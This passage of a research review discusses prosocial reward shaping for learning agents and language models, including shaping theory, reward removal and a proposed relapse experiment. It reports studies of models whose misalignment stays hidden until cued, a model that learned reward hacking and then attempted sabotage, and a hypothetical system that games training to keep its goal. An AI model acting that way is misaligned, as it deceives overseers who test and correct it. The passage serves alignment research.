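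The researchers then had pairs of agents act as competing sellers for 300 rounds, three times with each of two prompts. Selfish sellers who set their prices once would charge 1.47, and a monopolist would charge 1.93. These are the average prices at the end:

| Agents | Prompt stressing long-run profit | Prompt stressing competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, untrained | 1.84 | 1.53 |
| Selfish training | 1.73 | 1.48 |
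| Moral training | 1.64 | 1.44 |

The formula the agent trained on predicts higher prices, although Lu and colleagues consider lower prices, which benefit customers, consistent with Kantian preferences. A seller that considers what it would earn if its rival charged the same price has a reason to charge more, since both profit when both prices rise. With κ at ½, two such sellers setting prices once would settle at about 1.71. Customers aren't players in this game, so the sellers' utility doesn't include their losses. The moral agents' restraint must have come from something else, perhaps what GPT-4o associates with behaving morally.

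### How transparent is an explicit reward?

Developers usually align language models using people's preferences between pairs of answers. Tennant and colleagues object that the resulting values are implicit, so nobody can read them or check them in advance. Existing models' behaviour supports this concern. In Lu and colleagues' games, GPT-4o nearly always cooperated, while o3-mini and o4-mini, two small reasoning models from the same developer, almost never did. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports that cooperation differs across both developers and model generations.

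An explicit reward can at least be criticised before training begins. The deontological reward, for instance, never penalises harm to a partner who has just defected, so an agent that forgives such a partner earns the same reward as one that aims to hurt it. The rule therefore allows vengeful spite, and it treats an accidental defection like a deliberate one. The utilitarian reward does count the defector's losses, but an agent trained on it is as easy to exploit as the summed-reward agents in the bargaining games.

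However, the reward doesn't show what the model has learned from it. It would have been hard to predict from the utilitarian reward that the agent would cooperate in Defective Coordination, or from the *homo moralis* formula that sellers would undercut the competitive price. *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics* similarly argues that published principles don't show how a system will trade them off against payoffs and competing interests. It recommends testing behaviour as well as documenting the principles. Explicit rewards need the same tests, but they make it easier to say what the result should be.

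Moral rewards also require information that may be hard to get. To calculate the utilitarian reward, a designer needs both players' payoffs or a reliable estimate of them. That is simple with a payoff table but much harder when the other party is a company or a person with private interests. The deontological reward needs only a record of the partner's last move, which Tennant and colleagues count as an advantage, but someone still has to decide which moves are defections. The Prisoner's Dilemma defines one of its two actions as defection, whereas picking an apple in Harvest is harmless in a dense patch and destructive in a thin one, so the designer would have to build that distinction into the rule.

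The designer also has to choose whose rule to use. *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment* (2023) notes that ethical standards can come from an individual's own values or from the norms of an institution or society, and that these may conflict. An and Du's method leaves much of the decision to another language model, Claude. The reward for matching a label is explicit, but Claude chooses each label using judgement it acquired partly through the kind of preference training that explicit rewards were meant to replace.

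## What happens when the shaping is removed or the environment changes

Developers rarely keep giving an agent a prosocial reward indefinitely. They may release the agent without further training, train it on another objective, or deploy it among agents it has never encountered. These situations differ, although people describe them all as removing the shaping, and an agent that stays harmless in one may not in another.

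### Three changes that are easy to confuse

The mildest way to remove shaping is to drop the reward term after training. The reward only affects how training adjusts a policy, so dropping the term once the policy is frozen doesn't change what the agent does. Many evaluations do this. In *LLM-ALSO*, Wu, Zheng and Xiong (2026) give cooperative foraging agents an extra reward during training and switch it off when scoring them. Baker also tested agents trained in random groups by scoring them only on their own rewards. Good scores in such a test mean that the shaping taught the agent something useful, but they don't show how the agent would change if it were trained further on the original reward.

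The inequity-averse agents in Cleanup and Harvest could observe every agent's reward traces. If a developer removes these traces along with the penalty, the policy receives observations unlike any it trained on, and its behaviour may well change.

A developer can also continue training on the raw reward. The policy then shifts towards behaviour that earns that reward, which in a social dilemma includes harming other agents. Or the developer can freeze the policy and change its environment, for example by making apples scarcer or replacing a familiar partner with a stranger.

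Suppose an agent learned to harm others and prosocial shaping then stopped it. The harmful strategy is removed if the agent now behaves and learns like one that never had it. It is hidden if something in the network still makes harm more likely, or easier to relearn, although ordinary tests don't reveal it. These are the predictions:

| Change | If the strategy is removed | If it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
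| Term dropped, policy frozen, same setting | No harm | No harm |
| Training continues on the raw reward | Harm returns if it pays, but no faster than a never-harmful agent learns it | Harm returns faster than that |
| Policy frozen, new setting or partners | No more harm than a never-harmful agent does | More harm, especially where the setting resembles one in which harm used to pay |

A relapse alone proves little, because any competent learner will take up harmful behavior if it is rewarded. This is why the comparison with a never-harmful agent matters. Damage in a new setting can also come from the prosocial training itself. For example, the utilitarian agent trained by Tennant and colleagues kept cooperating in a game where cooperation left both players worse off.

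### Shaping that leaves the incentives alone

Potential-based shaping is safe to drop because it never changes which policies are best. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for moving from s to s′. Over a whole run these payments cancel. The agent receives the potential of each state when it arrives and pays it back when it leaves, so if the run ends in a state with zero potential, only −Φ(s₀) is left, where s₀ is the starting state. Every policy's return shifts by the same amount, and their ranking stays as it was.

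Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved this for a single agent. They also proved that any other reward for moving between states, except a rescaling of the original reward, can change which policies are optimal in some environments. Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several learners. If the other players' policies are fixed, a player's policies keep their ranking, so its best responses stay the same. The Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies where no player gains by changing only its own, therefore stay the same too. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, proved the converse, that for any shaping reward between states that lacks this form,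 there may be a game whose equilibria it changes.

Devlin and Kudenko's experiment shows the difference. Two agents either take a safe route worth 9 or enter a state where matching actions earn 10 and mismatched actions lose 10. The researchers tried a badly chosen potential that was highest in the mismatch state, and separately a plain bonus for going there. In the table, the potential at the end of the run is zero, and the bonus column leaves out a payment for the starting state that every route earns:

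| Route | Raw reward | With the bad potential | With the plain bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 9 | 4 | 9 |
| Risky, actions match | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Risky, actions mismatch | −10 | −15 | 30 |

The potential subtracts 5 from the total reward of every route, while the bonus gives the worst outcome the highest total reward. Agents with the bonus learned to mismatch, but agents with the bad potential never settled on mismatching.

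The potential still affected which equilibrium the agents reached. They learned to match in 72% of runs without shaping, in 100% with a well-chosen potential, and in none with the bad one, where they took the safe route instead. Devlin and Kudenko explain this by proving that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing a Q-learner's initial estimates of what its actions are worth. When several agents learn together, different initial estimates can lead them to a different equilibrium.

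So a potential can't remove a harmful equilibrium, but it can steer agents towards a better one if the game has one. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In the repeated game, two tit-for-tat players are also in equilibrium if γ is at least one third, because defecting gains 1 point now and loses 3 in the next round. Devlin and Kudenko cite a 2008 study by Babes and colleagues in which one shaped agent led an unshaped partner to a joint policy with a higher average reward. Cooperation reached this way has a good chance of continuing after the shaping is removed, because the raw reward also supports it.

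### Setting a prosocial weight back to zero

Social-preference rewards generally work the other way, by changing the equilibria. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma used earlier trains on its own payoff plus w times the other's:

| Outcome for the agent | w = 0 | w = ½ |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4.5 |
| It cooperates, the other defects | 0 | 2 |
| It defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 4 |
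| Both defect | 1 | 1.5 |

Whatever the other player does, cooperating changes the agent's reward by 3w − 1. At w = ½ the agent gains half a point by cooperating, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Removing the added term sets w to 0, which makes cooperating lose 1 point and mutual defection the only equilibrium. In a single round, a potential would add the same amount to all four outcomes, but this term adds 1.5, 2, 0 and 0.5 at w = ½, so it isn't a potential. Potential-based shaping would have left the equilibria unchanged, so the designer had to use a different kind of term to remove the dilemma, and the dilemma returns when that term is removed.

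How soon behaviour follows is a separate matter. Let p be the probability that the agent cooperates. In the simplest model of policy-gradient learning, the log-odds of cooperating, log(p/(1 − p)), change at the rate

p(1 − p)(3w − 1)

When p is close to 1, the agent hardly ever defects, so it rarely receives the higher reward that defecting now brings. After w drops to zero, an agent that cooperates 99% of the time takes about 8 times as long to fall to 50% as one that cooperates 90% of the time, and an agent that starts at 99.9% takes 76 times as long. A researcher who stopped the experiment too early could easily mistake this delay for a lasting change of motive. Climbing from 50% to 99% at w = ½ takes twice as long as falling back at w = 0, because the incentive to cooperate at w = ½ is half as strong as the incentive to defect at w = 0.

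This model has only one adjustable number, p, so two agents with the same p are identical whatever their histories, and neither can have a hidden strategy. A hidden strategy requires a network in which training can change the visible behaviour while leaving parts of the network unchanged.

A good outcome is more likely to last after the shaping is removed in games where the raw reward already supports it. In a Stag Hunt, a prosocial reward makes agents more willing to risk hunting together. If both hunt reliably by the time the prosocial term is removed, each still does best by hunting. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a guilt term can make mutual cooperation an equilibrium alongside mutual defection, but once its weight returns to zero, mutual defection is the only equilibrium.

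Whether cooperation lasts also depends on what the agents learned under the shaping. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents that learned tit-for-tat could keep cooperating out of self-interest if training gives enough weight to later rounds. Agents that learned to cooperate unconditionally have no such incentive, since each can defect on the other without losing anything later. Summed rewards tend to produce unconditional cooperators, so agents trained on them may be especially quick to return to defecting once training on their own reward resumes.

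### Switching the reward halfway through

Tennant and colleagues changed the reward partway through training, though from selfish to moral. They fine-tuned their small language model for 500 episodes with its own points as the reward, then for another 500 with either the deontological or the utilitarian reward. Cooperation rose after the switch, both against a tit-for-tat player and against another learning model, but not as far as in agents that had received a moral reward for all 1,000 episodes.

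That shortfall might mean that the selfish strategy was hard to unlearn under the new reward, or only that the agents had half as much moral training. A control group with 500 moral episodes and no selfish ones would have distinguished between these explanations.

In later tests with frozen policies and unfamiliar action labels, the switched agents played much like those trained only on moral rewards. The researchers call this unlearning, by which they mean that the agent reorders its priorities, without necessarily losing any knowledge. The tests don't distinguish between an agent that has lost its selfish strategy and one that has merely stopped using it, because nobody then retrained the agents on game payoffs to see how quickly defection returned.

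*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) also starts from selfish policies. Agents exchange part of their rewards, and the share each keeps is lowered to find the level at which the group becomes cooperative. In Cleanup, lowering self-interest improved the group's result up to a point. In one game with seven agents, the group collected less under full sharing than a single agent could alone, because the agents had trouble coordinating. In a mushroom game, sharing didn't help. These results concern how much shaping it takes to get selfish agents to cooperate, not how much of it a designer could later withdraw, and the two amounts may differ.

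### Which earlier goal shows

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examines in more detail what one stage of training leaves behind. The researchers trained agents to reach an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. The main analysis covered 108 agents, 96 of which then trained for a second stage with a different object. The researchers tested each agent in mazes where it could choose between two objects, running each of 276 different pairs 100 times.

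Across the whole set of agents, features that appeared only in the first stage of training kept much of their value after the second. For example, an agent that trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue objects and diamonds.

Three things influenced which goal the agent pursued in an unfamiliar maze. The first was how salient each feature was. Shape usually mattered more than colour, crosses mattered most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, mattered least. The other two were whether the two stages shared a feature and, if they did, the order of the stages. A shared feature grew in value while the new feature gained less, and changing the order could change the result considerably.

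Brown and Young explain this with a model in which training raises the value of the current goal's features until the goal as a whole is attractive enough, and then stops. In a simplified version, all features are equally salient and training stops when a goal's two features add up to 2:

| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 1 | 1 | 1 |
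| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

After training on a red diamond, the agent already values a red cross at 1, so the second stage adds only 1 more, split equally between red and cross. The value of diamonds doesn't fall, so the agent would choose a green diamond over a green cross, even though crosses were its most recent goal.

The full model, with different saliences, picked the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that used only the last stage did so in 77.3%, and one that used both stages but not their order did so in 87.1%. So earlier training mattered a good deal, but its order mattered mostly in particular cases.

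Whether later training removes a harmful habit depends on what that training contains. In the 96 two-stage runs, the old object was absent from the new mazes unless it was the goal again, so nothing discouraged the agent from pursuing it. When an unrewarded object is present during training, the model predicts that its features lose value, because pursuing it interferes with reaching the goal. Prosocial shaping most resembles training with the unrewarded object present if it takes place where harm is possible and tempting. If an agent learned to fire at rivals when apples were scarce, and its prosocial training took place only among plentiful apples, it might never meet the situation that triggers the old behaviour, and the shaping would leave the habit intact.

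This is an extrapolation from single agents in small mazes. Brown and Young used one network design and one random seed for each training sequence, and no agent in their study could harm another.

### Good behaviour that depends on the prompt

Language models show a similar pattern. Earlier work found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave on tasks unrelated to coding. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, tried to repair such models by fine-tuning them on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest chat. The resulting models could pass the standard test questions and still give misaligned answers when the prompt contained cues from the coding data, such as an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

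Mixing the good and bad examples together had the same effect. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of ordinary prompts, but to 22.3% of prompts with the Python formatting. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was on a fishing trip.

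Dubiński and colleagues note that these repairs often reduced misbehaviour even when the cues were present. The repairs therefore removed some of the problem and hid some of it, and testing without the cues couldn't show how much was removed and how much was only hidden.

They cite an earlier reinforcement learning case in which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model on real coding tasks that it could pass by cheating (*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, November 2025). The model learned to cheat, and also began to cooperate with malicious users and attempt sabotage in other settings. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts then made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in agentic tasks, where a model carries out work instead of only answering. More varied safety training worked better, as we would expect if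 each kind of training mainly corrects behaviour in the situations it covers.

None of these models received a prosocial reward, and their misbehaviour wasn't a strategy in a game with other agents. The results are still a reason to distrust a good score from an agent shaped and tested only in small matrix games. A selfish model that learns to cooperate in those games might still act selfishly when it manages a shared budget.

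### Do early motives last?

Whether it is better to shape an agent early or late depends on how much the course of its training affects its final goals. Macé and colleagues consider two extremes in their plan for reducing spite.

If training is highly path-dependent, an AI starts out with rough motives that help it get reward, and these eventually settle into a fairly stable goal. By then, a capable system may understand that it is in training and conclude that earning high reward until its release best serves that goal. Later shaping would then change its behavior in training but not its goal.

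With little path dependence, the history washes out. What matters is which policies do best on the final training objective, and which of those the network tends to learn. An early prosocial phase would then do no good once it was over, but a harmful early phase would do no lasting damage either:

| | Early motives persist | Only the final objective matters |
|---|---|---|
| Prosocial training first, raw reward later | Some restraint may survive | Harm returns wherever it pays |
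| Raw reward first, prosocial training later | Harm may remain underneath | Harm goes, for as long as the prosocial reward stays |

Developers have a difficult job at both extremes. If early motives persist, they have to predict which motives an environment will produce and how those will combine into a goal. If only the final objective matters, they have to get the network to learn the intended goal instead of a deceptive substitute, and to keep that goal in situations outside training.

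The evidence so far doesn't fit either column well. Brown and Young's last-stage-only model predicted less well than the full one, which suggests that the final objective isn't all that matters. But in the experiments by Piche and colleagues, training on individual reward wore away the cooperation that language models started with. The results may differ because individual reward directly opposed cooperation, while nothing in Brown and Young's second set of mazes opposed the first goal. If so, an old motive lasts when later training leaves it alone, and fades when later training gives the agent chances to act on it and penalizes doing so. This guess fits both results, but neither study set out to test it.

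Macé and colleagues had said that evidence about the long-term influence of early motives would change their view of whether work on spite is worthwhile. The maze results are encouraging for them in one respect, because early training had predictable effects. But the results also give reason for caution about using a prosocial phase to undo the effects of a competitive one.

### The experiment nobody seems to have run

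No published study appears to have trained agents to harm others, used a prosocial reward to stop them, then removed that reward and measured how much harm returns. Gathering would be a good first environment for this experiment because attacks there are easy to count and have a clear purpose.

The agents would first train on their own reward with scarce apples, until they attacked regularly. They would then train on their own reward plus the other player's until attacks became rare. After that, the researchers would copy each agent. One copy would stay frozen and face new conditions, and another would go back to training on its own reward. Several control groups would need to go through the same final stage:

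| Group | Early training | Later training | What it controls for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformed | Own reward | Prosocial reward | (the agents being tested) |
| Never harmful | Prosocial reward | Prosocial reward | How fast any cooperative agent learns to attack |
| Marksmen | Prosocial reward, plus points for hitting moving targets that aren't players | Prosocial reward | Skill with the beam |
| Neutral shaping | Own reward | Own reward plus a potential-based term | Extra training with a term that leaves incentives unchanged |
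| Selfish | Own reward | Own reward | How much harm the game rewards |

The marksmen are a control for aiming skill, since hitting a moving rival takes practice. A reformed agent might relapse quickly only because it can still aim, even if it has no remaining motive to attack. If it relapsed faster than the marksmen as well, the case for a hidden strategy would be much stronger.

The main measure would be the number of training steps before an agent attacks half as often as the selfish group. The reformed, never-harmful and marksman groups should enter the final stage with similar attack rates and the same minimum exploration rate, because an agent that almost never fires takes a long time to discover that firing is rewarded. The researchers could also lower the prosocial weight in small steps and record the weight at which attacks return. If reformed agents start attacking again at a weight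 that still restrains the never-harmful ones, their history still affects their behavior, even though both groups seemed equally peaceful at the start.

The frozen copies' partners should come from separate training runs and include one that never fires, one that fires first and one that only fires back. Attacks on the partner that never fires would suggest that the agent still exploits weakness, while attacks on the one that fires first could be self-defence. Varying the supply of apples would also help, since attacks when apples are plentiful would suggest a leftover habit or a preference for causing harm.

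Looking inside the network could reveal a strategy that behaviour doesn't, but simple probes would be easy to misread. A classifier might find that a reformed agent still tracks when it has a clear shot, but a peaceful agent could need the same information to stay out of the way. Intervening on the network would give stronger evidence. The researchers could find the pattern of activity that preceded shots during the selfish stage, add it to the reformed network and count the attacks, using random patterns of the same strength as a control. If the old pattern still triggered well-aimed attacks, the network would still contain the computations that produce them, though the agent might never use them unprompted.

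Single runs would not be enough, because one or two runs in a group often go badly wrong in this field. Even if none of 20 reformed agents relapsed, the true relapse rate could be as high as 14%.

A version with language models would need little compute, since Tennant and colleagues ran all their training on single graphics processors. It needs only a third stage, so that the models train for 500 episodes on game payoffs, 500 on a moral reward and 500 on game payoffs again. One comparison group would train on a moral reward for the first 1,000 episodes, and another would skip the first stage and start with the 500 episodes of moral reward. Researchers should test every group before and after the final stage, using the original action labels, new labels, rearranged payoff tables and stories without payoffs, because a selfish habit tied to one of these cues could go unnoticed under the others.
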